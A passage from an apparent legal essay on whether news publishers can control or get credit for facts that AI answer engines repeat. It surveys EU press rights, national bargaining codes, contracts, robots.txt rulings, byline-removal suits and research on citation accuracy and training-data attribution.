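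The right belongs to publishers established in an EU member state. It covers newspapers, magazines and news websites, but not scientific journals or independent blogs. It binds online services, but individual readers may still share articles non-commercially. Journalists are entitled to an appropriate share of the money it brings in. The right lasts two years from the 1 January after publication, according to the briefing note *New EU Copyright Directive*, so a story published in March 2026 is covered until the end of 2028.

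A publisher that relies on Article 15 does not have to show which journalist wrote an article or whether the journalist signed over the copyright. But the right does not cover hyperlinks, single words or "very short extracts", or, under the preamble, "mere facts". Article 15 therefore does not stop an answer engine from writing "The city hid 212 failed lead tests" and linking to the newspaper.

### Like Company v. Google

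The EU Court of Justice is now considering how the right applies to chatbots. Like Company, a Hungarian firm, runs ad-funded news portals. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article, naming the site. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer described a special pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the dolphins. The article mentioned neither. Like Company sued under Article 15 and claimed no copyright in its articles.

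Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges have yet to rule. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, summarises his advice. In his view, the right protects the particular form in which a publication expresses the news, but not the news itself. A chatbot's operator risks infringing the right if the chatbot got round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo reads either condition as enough for infringement.

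An answer that gives every fact in an article may leave the user with no need to open it. That is lawful on Szpunar's test, because an answer is unlawful only if it replaces the article by reproducing its expression. The New York judges drew much the same line in the Nikkei case, but Szpunar differs from them in two ways that favour publishers. He would hold the operator responsible for unlawful answers when they are inherent in its business model or when it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them, which would leave little room for Perplexity's argument that users are to blame. He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots.

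Google has academic support for a narrower reading of Article 15. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that a chatbot summary falls outside the article if it paraphrases and stays within a very short extract. Szpunar agrees about bare facts and thought Like Company's own example probably did not infringe, but Rijo notes that he does not treat paraphrase as a defence in itself. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the case "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious, so the judges may say less than publishers hope.

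If the newspaper in the scoop example were European and had published its story openly, it would have no claim over the one-line answer. If the engine had bypassed a paywall to get the story, Szpunar's test would give the newspaper a claim even over that one line, because the unlawful access would make the copy the engine used to produce the answer unlawful too. Nothing else in EU law comes as close to giving control over a fresh fact. But the paywall would also keep a story about lead in the water from most of the people who drink it, and the claim would lose most of its value once another paper reported the finding openly.

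Szpunar believes his reading leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. He argues that the claim about bargaining conflicts with one Szpunar makes eight points earlier. Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search results that bring most of its readers, while the chatbot can use other publishers' articles.

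This objection is good for ordinary news and for Google. It is weaker for Perplexity, because a publisher can block Perplexity's crawler and still appear in Google's results. It is also weaker for a scoop. For the hour or so when only one newspaper has the lead-test story, an AI company cannot get it from another publisher. The newspaper's bargaining position is then as strong as Szpunar supposes, but it has little time to negotiate a contract.

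### Whether a state can replace refusal with payment

Italy tried to solve the bargaining problem by letting its communications regulator, AGCOM, set "fair compensation" when a publisher and an online service cannot agree. AGCOM starts from the advertising revenue that the service earns from the publisher's articles and subtracts what the publisher earns from the visits the service sends. It can award up to 70% of the rest. If a service earned €10,000 from a newspaper's articles and sent visits worth €2,000, the newspaper could get at most €5,600. If an answer engine sent the newspaper almost no visitors, AGCOM would subtract almost nothing.

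Meta challenged the scheme, and the Court of Justice ruled on 12 May 2026. Rosati (2026) explains in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* that the court accepted that a regulator may set the payment, on two conditions. Publishers must keep the power to forbid the use, because a member state cannot reduce that power to a right to be paid, and a service must owe nothing if it does not use the publications.

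Belgium's law of 2022 sets up negotiations under an official's supervision. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises his opinion on the law, given on 19 November 2026. He would allow Belgium to supervise the talks and to make services hand over the information needed to calculate a price, provided the publisher keeps it confidential. He says either side must remain free to walk away. The duty to share information could matter more to newspapers than the talks, since only an engine's operator knows how often the engine used their work.

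Under both schemes, payment depends on the use of a publication's expression. An operator that takes only the finding about the lead tests has not used the publication in the sense of Article 15, so neither regulator could order it to pay.

Rosati concludes from the Italian ruling that proposals to let AI companies train without consent, in return for a compulsory payment, have no legal foundation. That is probably right about a national parliament acting alone, but the EU legislature could amend the directive and has already limited owners' rights with its text and data mining exceptions.

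### Australia and Canada

Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, in force since March 2021, the Treasurer may designate a large platform, which must then bargain with registered news businesses. The code creates no new property right. If talks fail, each side submits a final offer and an arbitration panel must normally choose one, which discourages extreme bids. The panel must consider what the news is worth to the platform, what the platform is worth to the publisher, and what the publisher reasonably spends on producing news.

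That last item makes the gatherer's cost legally relevant, which copyright law had not done. No panel has applied it. Facebook removed news from its Australian pages for about a week in February 2021, and the government softened the bill. Google and Facebook then signed private deals with publishers. Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator, estimated that these were worth more than A$200 million a year. The Treasurer never designated either company. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, and the government responded by proposing a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

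Canada's Online News Act of 2023 works similarly. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, which was lawful because a company that carries no news owes nothing. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in exchange for an exemption. A nonprofit collective divides the money among news organisations, largely according to how many journalists they employ.

In Canada, payments therefore depend on payroll. A newspaper with 20 journalists gets the same amount whether they spend seven months investigating the city's water or rewrite press releases. The formula is crude, but salaries are most of the cost of the water investigation, and nobody has to prove who first established a fact or count how often a machine repeated it. No other scheme comes as close to paying for the work of gathering facts.

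Both countries wrote their laws for links and extracts, so they apply oddly to AI answers. Under the Australian code, a platform makes news available if it reproduces the content, shows an extract or provides a link. The Canadian act covers reproducing any portion of the news or making access to it easier by any means. An engine that states the lead-test finding in its own words and links to the newspaper would meet either definition, but without the link it probably would not. An operator worried only about bargaining laws would therefore save money by giving no credit. The hot-news claim has the opposite effect, since naming the source defeats most of it.

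For now, this temptation is mostly theoretical. The Australian code binds a company only once the Treasurer designates it, and Canada's regulations cover only search engines and social media services with at least 20 million Canadian users a month and C$1 billion in worldwide revenue. An answer engine might count as a search engine, but few are large enough.

### India's proposed royalty for training

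In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to the owners. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception.

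The proposal would spare developers from negotiating with millions of owners, the practical difficulty that led Lemley and Casey to favour free copying. Owners would be paid but would lose control over how their work is used. An Indian newspaper, for example, could no longer hold back its archive to get a better price, or make a developer name it in answers.

This licence would pay for protected expression in a training corpus, whatever the model learned from it. If the body collected $100 million in a year and divided it equally among 20 million registered articles, the newspaper would receive $5 for the lead-test story, and a site that rewrote the story in ten minutes would receive the same. The body could weight the payments by length, readership or spending on reporting, but then it would have to check millions of claims. It would pay nothing for a table too unoriginal for copyright,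 however much the firm spent on it. Because the proposal targets training, it would help with the model that states the finding a year later but do little about the engine that repeats it within four minutes.

### Competition law and AI answers in search

Competition authorities can act when a dominant company uses its strength in one market to impose unfair terms, without deciding who owns the material. When Article 15 took effect in France in 2019, Google announced that it would show extracts only from publishers that allowed it to do so for free. In April 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. It fined the company €500 million in 2021 for disobeying and €250 million in 2024 for breaking later commitments, partly because Google had trained its chatbot on publishers' articles without telling them.

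Authorities have since turned to AI answers in search. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages for these answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, had sued Google in Washington that September over similar conduct. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages in ordinary search results but out of AI answers.

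A rule like the British one would fix the weakness that Schrepel found in Szpunar's reasoning. The newspaper could withhold its scoop from Google's AI answers and still appear in the results, so a resident who searched for news about the water would have to click. The rule would give the newspaper control over its page, but any payment would depend on what Google offered for it. Google could still take the finding from another paper that had not opted out. The newspaper would also have to set its preferences before publishing, because four minutes would be too little time to do so afterwards.

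### Contracts over facts that nobody owns

A contract can restrict what a person does with a fact because the person agreed to the restriction. The leading American case is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on disc. It charged businesses more than private buyers, and the private version came with a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the private version and sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

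Judge Easterbrook, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, assumed that the listings were no more original than Rural's in *Feist* but still ruled for ProCD. He held that the licence bound Zeidenberg and that the Copyright Act did not preempt it, because copyright is a right against everyone, whereas a contract affects only the people who make it. He added that the licence would not bind somebody who found the disc on the street.

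Europe reached a similar result in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a Dutch price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited this. The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. PR Aviation relied on the freedoms that the Database Directive guarantees to lawful users, which no contract can remove. The Court of Justice held that those freedoms apply only to databases the directive protects. The owner of an unprotected database may restrict its users as tightly as national contract law allows, so Ryanair had more freedom to set terms than it would have had if the directive had protected its data.

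The firm with the spare-part table is in almost exactly ProCD's position. It can require every subscriber to promise not to feed the dimensions to an AI system, and it can sue any subscriber that does. The newspaper can put a similar promise in its subscription terms. If an AI company accepted those terms and used the lead-test story in its answers anyway, the newspaper could sue for breach, even though the company took only facts.

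### Strangers and preemption

The main difficulty with a contract claim is showing that the AI company agreed to anything. Its crawler does not usually click to accept terms, and a link to terms of use at the bottom of a public page does not by itself bind visitors. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco held that Meta's terms did not cover a company that collected public pages without logging in.

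A company that knows the terms is in a weaker position. Register.com, which registers internet domain names, let the public look up who had registered a name but forbade using the results for mass marketing. Verio used software to collect the new names every day and then approached the registrants as customers. Verio said it had never agreed to the terms, because they appeared only after each search. Judge Leval, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, rejected that argument in 2004. He compared Verio to a customer at a roadside apple stand who sees the price sign only after biting into an apple. The customer might escape paying on the first day, but not after coming back daily. An answer engine that fetches from the newspaper every few minutes, after its lawyers have received a letter quoting the terms, seems to be in much the same position as Verio.

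Preemption has since become the larger obstacle, and American courts disagree about it. Genius, a website where users transcribe song lyrics, suspected Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. It varied the apostrophes in its lyrics so that they spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's results. Genius did not own the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim, because a promise not to copy gives the website the same right that copyright would. Easterbrook's court would probably have ruled the other way.

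In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Meta had also sued. X did not own its users' posts but wanted to decide who could copy and sell them. Alsup thought that enforcing X's terms against everyone would create a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress made and left out fair use and the users' wishes.

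These rulings conflict with *ProCD* less than they seem to. Zeidenberg bought a product under a licence that distinguished him from other buyers, whereas X's terms applied to anyone who looked at a public page, and a contract that binds everyone is hard to distinguish from a property right. The newspaper has a better case than X because it owns its articles, but to protect the scoop it must rely on the term that forbids repeating facts, and facts are what Congress most plainly left free.

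A promise to pay is easier to enforce than a promise not to copy. In 2012 the New York appeals court let a production company sue a television network that had allegedly used its idea for a series after implicitly promising to pay for it. Copyright gives nobody a right to be paid for an idea, so the promise would give the company a right that copyright does not. On the same reasoning, the newspaper could sell an AI company early access to its findings for a fee on each use, and enforce the fee even though it doesn't own the facts. But it can get such a promise only from a company that wants something it can't get without paying.

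### Robots.txt and locked doors

Publishers have long used robots.txt files to list the pages that crawlers should stay out of. The technical standard for these files states that their rules are not a form of access authorisation, and a crawler that reads the file can still fetch those pages.

Ziff Davis, which rarely uses paywalls, used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away and alleged that it came anyway. It sued under section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In December 2025 Judge Stein (2025) dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the file and open the page without a password or special process. Even if the file did count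 as a control, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which means something like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer. In a further order three days later, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim because he considered the new version futile.

The scholar Eric Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, sees consequences for other laws, because claims for trespass to computers also depend on whether a site has a gate and whether the gate is closed. He writes that if he were a scraper, he would cite the ruling to argue that robots.txt has no legal effect. In the EU, robots.txt can count as an opt-out from text and data mining, so the same file may be legally binding in Paris but not in New York.

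Judge Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that makes a defendant give up a benefit it would be unfair to keep. Ziff Davis argued that its claim concerned the use of its articles to develop technology, which it said was different from copying them. The judge treated this as a complaint about copying and held the claim preempted, as courts in California had done in earlier AI cases. The ruling weakens Balganesh's suggestion that unjust enrichment would be a better foundation for hot news than property. Under it, the newspaper has no general claim that an AI company was unjustly enriched by the newspaper's seven months of work.

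Publishers do better in court when a technical barrier actually blocks access to their content. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells data scraped from Google's search results, and Perplexity, which it accuses of using such data to obtain Reddit's posts. Reddit says it planted a post that only Google's crawler could reach and found its contents in Perplexity's answers within hours. The defendants allegedly got past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court allowed most of the circumvention claims to proceed and dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted.

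Section 1201 prohibits bypassing access controls on copyrighted works, even to reach facts that copyright doesn't protect. The newspaper's story is copyrighted, so an engine that bypasses its paywall to read the number 212 may break the law. Appeals courts disagree about whether the bypass must have some connection to copyright infringement, and the engine's operator would argue that repeating a fact infringes nothing. The firm can't use the section if its table is too unoriginal for copyright. Damages may be small even for the newspaper, because the statute sets them at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and an engine needs to get in only once. To recover more, the newspaper would have to prove its actual losses.

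### Price tags for crawlers

Since 2025 several companies have offered publishers a way to charge crawlers automatically. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, introduced its "pay per crawl" service in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server refuses and returns the price with code 402, "Payment Required". This code has been part of the web's basic protocol since the 1990s, but hardly anyone had used it. The crawler gets the page if it repeats the request and agrees to the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which prevents others from impersonating a crawler that pays.

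Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo, Ziff Davis and others backed that September, lets publishers state their terms in a form that software can read. A publisher adds a link in robots.txt to a file stating whether AI companies may use its pages for free, for credit, for a subscription, or for a fee on each crawl or each answer. Unless a server also blocks crawlers that refuse the terms, the file would, under Judge Stein's reasoning, be no more of a barrier than a sign on a lawn. It might still help to prove, as in Verio's case, that a regular visitor knew the terms.

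Crawlers do not reliably obey robots.txt files. TollBit, a content-licensing platform, reported that the share of AI bots' visits that ignored these files rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the spring of 2025. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity about the sites and received details of their contents. It accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser whenever a site blocked the declared one. Perplexity denied this and said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. In the same test OpenAI's crawler read the file and stopped. Blocking that depends on recognising a crawler works best when the company is willing to identify it.

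A fee on each crawl suits the scoop badly. An engine that fetches the lead-test story once can answer every later question from its stored copy, so at one cent a page the newspaper would earn one cent from that engine. To recover its $150,000, the newspaper would have to charge the first operator that much, and the operator would wait for another paper's version instead. A fee on each answer fits better, because revenue grows with the number of people who learn the fact. If 50,000 residents asked about the water on the first day, the newspaper would need $3 an answer to cover its costs, while a fee of one cent would bring in $500. The newspaper would also have to trust the operator's count of those answers. And the site that rewrote the story at 9:02 may let every crawler in for free, in which case the operator could get the fact there without paying.

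## Naming the source: legal duties and what AI systems can do

Naming a source costs an answer engine far less than paying a licence fee or a royalty, but almost no law requires anyone to name the source of a fact. The laws that come closest protect the text in which the fact appears.

### Plagiarism and the duty to credit

Plagiarism, or presenting somebody else's work as one's own, breaks professional norms that cover facts and ideas as well as words. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters in its code never to plagiarise and always to attribute. A reporter who rewrote the lead-test story without mentioning the newspaper could lose her job, though she had infringed no copyright. The duty to attribute fades as a fact becomes common knowledge, because nobody expects a source for that. In the first week a careful reporter would credit the newspaper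 for the count of 212, and ten years later she would probably just state it.

Employers, editors and universities enforce these norms, so the norms work best on people with a career to lose. Under one American regulation, scientists funded by the federal health agencies commit misconduct if they take another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit, and the government can bar them from further grants. Results are facts, so this is a legal duty to credit facts. But the duty is a condition of the grant, so it does not bind a company for what its chatbot tells the public.

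Copyright law has its own credit rules. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, added in 1928, gives authors a moral right to claim authorship of their work, which they keep even after selling the copyright. In France, the reporter could object if a website reprinted her story under another name, but not if a stranger wrote a sentence giving the count of 212, because that sentence is not her work. Under Britain's statute, people who write to report current events, or who write for newspapers, magazines or encyclopedias, have no right to be identified as the author. US federal law gives an attribution right only to makers of certain visual art, such as paintings and signed, limited-edition photographs.

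The Berne Convention also lets people quote published works without permission, provided they name the source and any author whose name appears on it. An answer engine in Europe that relied on this rule to reprint the newspaper's sentence about the spreadsheet would have to name the newspaper and the reporter. If the engine put the finding in its own words, it would owe no credit, because the duty applies only when it uses the original wording under this rule.

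American hot-news law covers facts, but crediting the source works as a defence. Justice Holmes would have let INS publish AP's news immediately if it credited AP, and accurate attribution helped Fly defeat the investment firms' claim.

### Why trademark law does not help

In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out most trademark claims against companies that pass off another's findings as their own. Fox had let its copyright lapse in a 1949 television series about the Second World War, based on General Eisenhower's memoir. Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut them to a little over half their length, and sold the result as its own production without mentioning Fox. Fox sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which prohibits false statements about the "origin" of goods.

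Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous court of eight, held that the "origin of goods" means the producer of the physical product on sale, not the author of any idea or communication it contains. Dastar had made the cassettes, so it had told buyers the truth about their origin. Scalia wrote that any other reading would give authors a kind of perpetual copyright.

He had two practical worries that apply equally well to AI answers. Sellers would have to trace each work back through everyone who contributed to it, and the Lanham Act does not require a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". Leaving off a creator's name could also count as passing off, and including it could suggest that the creator had approved the product, so sellers would risk a suit either way.

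The newspaper therefore cannot sue an answer engine under federal trademark law for leaving out its name. Scalia's opinion in *Dastar* left one small exception open, suggesting that a seller who misdescribes a product in its advertising might still be liable for false advertising. An AI company that advertised "our own investigations" and delivered the newspaper's might face such a claim, but one that only gave an answer without a source would not.

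### Stripping the byline

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, protects copyright management information (CMI): the title, author, owner and similar details attached to a copy of a work. It forbids intentionally removing these details or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed them. In a suit by the news site The Intercept, Judge Rakoff explained that this claim differs from infringement because the wrong is removing the information, not copying the article (opinion on FindLaw). A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. Publishers can generally sue without registering their copyrights, which many news sites never did.

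A plaintiff must prove that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had good reason to know, that doing so would encourage, enable or hide an infringement. A web editor who loses a byline through a formatting error is not liable under this rule, because the removal was unintentional. Nor is a librarian who strips bylines to save space and has no reason to expect infringement.

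In April 2025 Judge Stein considered whether three sets of publishers had alleged enough about the removal of such details from training data for their claims against OpenAI to proceed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the *Daily News* group and the Center for Investigative Reporting named two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that OpenAI allegedly used to extract text for a dataset called WebText. Dragnet separates the main article from footers and copyright notices. The Center alleged that Newspaper could have extracted authors and titles, but that OpenAI chose to leave them out so the results would match those from Dragnet, which usually couldn't extract them.

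The New York Times gave less detail about the process. It argued that because ChatGPT's copies of its articles lacked bylines, OpenAI must have removed them in training. Judge Stein pointed out that those outputs were only excerpts, so the training copies could have included the names even though the answers did not. He dismissed the Times's claim but left the paper free to try again. He let the other two publishers' claims continue because their lawyers had supplied more technical detail, though all three publishers were probably complaining about much the same practice.

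On the second state of mind, he held that the infringement can be the defendant's own. OpenAI plausibly knew of the risk, because it had said publicly that it trained on copyrighted works and had promised to cover users' costs if someone accused them of infringement. The claims against Microsoft failed because none of the publishers had described any removal by Microsoft.

The publishers also lost their claims about distributing copies without CMI. Judge Stein found that the outputs contained only parts of articles, often out of order, and that many broke off mid-sentence. He required something close to a complete copy, because otherwise anyone who posted a few paragraphs without the byline could be liable. An answer that restates one finding in new words is much further from a copy than those excerpts.

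#### Who may sue

Plaintiffs can sue in American federal courts only if they have suffered a concrete injury, and New York judges disagreed over whether removing a byline inside a private dataset causes one. In November 2024, Judge McMahon decided that it does not and dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, observing that their real objection was to the unpaid use of their articles. Judge Rakoff disagreed three months later in the Intercept case, finding the injury close to the harm copyright has always addressed (Loeb & Loeb, 2025), and Judge Stein agreed with him.

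On 4 December 2026 the federal appeals court in New York revived the Raw Story suit by two votes to one. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Wesley relied on the copying. The publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorised copies of their articles while extracting the text, and that was enough of an injury for the suit to proceed. Judge Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the bylines had stayed on. The majority left open whether losing the byline is itself an injury. Raw Story (2026) called the decision a major victory but noted that it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

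Jacobs's objection is good. If an article trains a model without permission, the publisher loses the same licence fee whether or not the byline was attached. The majority let the case proceed because of the copying and did not address the value of credit.

#### Answers that never had a byline

The federal appeals court for the western states rejected a different use of section 1202 in September 2026. Programmers had published code on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft, under licences that let others reuse it if they kept the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, sometimes produced nearly identical code without those details. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury, but that they had no claim, because a tool that generates new code without a notice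 has not removed one from an existing copy. The programmers also argued that the developers had removed notices during training, but the judges did not consider this argument because the programmers had not properly preserved it.

EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. The ruling is hard on the programmers, whose licences asked for little except credit. It also means that section 1202 has little application to facts, because if reproducing code almost verbatim without credit does not violate the statute, rewording a finding without credit certainly doesn't.

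The newspaper could still claim that a developer stripped its name and the reporter's from the lead-test story before training. In December 2025, Judge Stein allowed Ziff Davis to pursue a claim of intentional removal. But the removal must encourage or hide copyright infringement, so the claim may fail if the training was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' claim over removed copyright management information because he had already found the training lawful. A win would bring the newspaper money for the missing byline, but it would not require the developer to make its model name the newspaper when someone asks about the water.

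### Credit for words the publisher never wrote

A publisher has a better claim when an AI system uses its name wrongly. The publishers suing Cohere complained that when its model answers with web search switched off, a user who asks for a particular article may get an invented one under the publisher's name. Judge McMahon let the trademark claims proceed in November 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, she thought that users might believe the text was genuine, especially since the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. Cohere relied on nominative fair use, a defence that lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner. The judge doubted that the defence would apply but did not decide the point.

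The *Daily News* group alleged dilution, the weakening of a famous mark, whether or not anyone is confused. Its complaint cited AI output that credited the *Chicago Tribune* with recommending an infant lounger that had been recalled, and *The Denver Post* with publishing research showing that smoking could cure asthma. Judge Stein let the dilution claims proceed in April 2025. Federal dilution law protects only marks that the general public across the country would recognise, so the newspaper in the scoop example would probably fail that test. It could still sue if readers were likely to be misled.

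Suppose an answer engine writes, "According to the newspaper, the mayor ordered staff to hide the tests," when the story blamed only the water officials. The newspaper might face angry calls and perhaps a threat of a libel suit, and it would have a plausible trademark claim. If the engine had reported the story accurately without naming a source, the newspaper would have no trademark claim.

The suits against Perplexity concern more than invented articles. CNN alleges that Perplexity falsely told users they could pay for an upgrade that included CNN's premium content. Encyclopædia Britannica (2025) objects that Perplexity shows Britannica's name beside incomplete versions of its entries without disclosing the omissions, and CNN makes a similar complaint. The upgrade allegation is a conventional trademark claim, but the omission allegation seems too broad because every summary leaves something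 out. If omission alone made a credit misleading, an engine that accurately named its source could be sued for doing so, which is the trap Scalia described in *Dastar*. A court could avoid this by asking whether the omissions changed the meaning.

### How an answer gets its citations

When an engine answers from retrieved pages, its software usually numbers the passages and passes them to the model with an instruction to put the right number after each statement. The software then turns the numbers into links. The model can choose the wrong number, because it predicts citation numbers much as it predicts any other word. Other systems write the answer first and use a separate program to match each sentence with the passage most like it. That program may pick a page that agrees with the sentence but played no part in producing it.

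In a March 2025 study for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested how well AI search tools identify the source of a news excerpt. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They gave each excerpt to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. In its 200 answers, Grok 3 also gave 154 links that led to error pages.

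That test was unusually demanding, since few people paste an unidentified paragraph into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used ordinary news questions in a study published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini and under 25% for each of the other three.

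In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Ilan Strauss, Jangho Yang and colleagues checked about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled models for missing citations. Perplexity's Sonar model visited around ten relevant pages for each question and cited three or four. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Models answering the same questions added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page they visited, and the researchers concluded that this gap came from design choices, not technical limits. If Sonar read the newspaper's story along with nine others and chose its citations at random, it would credit the newspaper about a third of the time.

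Even a correct citation may not show where an answer came from. A model can state something it learned in training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Jonas Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited source. Such a citation can still help a reader check the claim. But if citations determined who got paid, the money could go to the publisher of a page the model never used.

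The companies have since replaced most of these products, so the percentages describe error rates in 2024 and 2025, not today's. The differences between products tested at the same time are more informative. An engine can cite much more of what it reads if its maker wants it to.

### Tracing a fact back through training

A model that answers without searching has no list of pages to cite. Researchers have tried to recover one through training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training passage contributed to a given output. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one document and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for billions of documents is impractical, so most methods approximate it. They count a passage as influential if training on it would push the model's weights in the same direction as an adjustment that makes the answer more likely.

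Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2022) used the term "fact tracing" for finding the examples that taught a model a particular fact. They tested methods on Wikipedia sentences that earlier researchers had labelled with the facts they contained, so they knew which training examples the methods should find. Methods that relied on the model's internal workings did worse than BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, without using the model.

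Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google improved the method and applied it at a much larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that influenced a model with eight billion weights. Their method was best at finding passages that changed the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages did state the fact, while others only strengthened general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of word answers a question about a birthplace. The influential passages and the passages that stated the fact overlapped more as the models grew larger, so tracing may work better on commercial systems than on the models tested.

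A developer that keeps its training data can search it for text that matches a model's answer. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and finds the same strings of words among trillions of training tokens within seconds. This works for long quotations, but a search for a short phrase such as "212 failed lead tests" would return every page that used it, without showing which page came first or whether the model learned the fact from any of them.

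The problem is worse for well-known facts. Suppose 5,000 training documents report that the city hid 212 failed tests, and the model gives the right answer 95% of the time. If developers remove the newspaper's original story and retrain the model, it will still be right about 95% of the time, because the other 4,999 documents contain the same fact. Removing any other single document would have the same result, so measured one at a time, no document contributed anything, although together they taught the model the fact. Dividing the credit equally would give the newspaper one part in 5,000.

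Neither measure reflects that the other 4,999 documents would not exist without the newspaper's investigation, because that dependence arose among reporters and editors and isn't recorded in the model's training calculations. Models learn by repetition, so the facts they have learned best are the ones whose source is hardest to isolate. Rare facts are easier to trace, because a handful of documents may be responsible for one, but models are less likely to have learned them at all.

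Developers could instead train a model to cite its sources. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each training document, then trained the model to give that identifier when asked for a source. This worked in their experiments without much loss of fluency, but they had to train the model on several rewritten versions of each document. Doing this for billions of web pages would be expensive, and the model would still cite the page it learned a fact from, even if the fact originated elsewhere.

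The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, large companies must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small regional newspaper might well be left off the list, and the list would not show which facts came from which site.

### Who found the 212 failed tests?

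The newspaper publishes at 9:00, and by evening 60 pages carry the finding, including those of the site that rewrote the story at 9:02, a television station and the city council. If the newspaper's page is behind a paywall, an engine may cite the television station's report instead. That citation is correct by the usual test because the report supports every word of the answer, but the newspaper gets nothing unless the station mentioned the newspaper and the engine repeated that.

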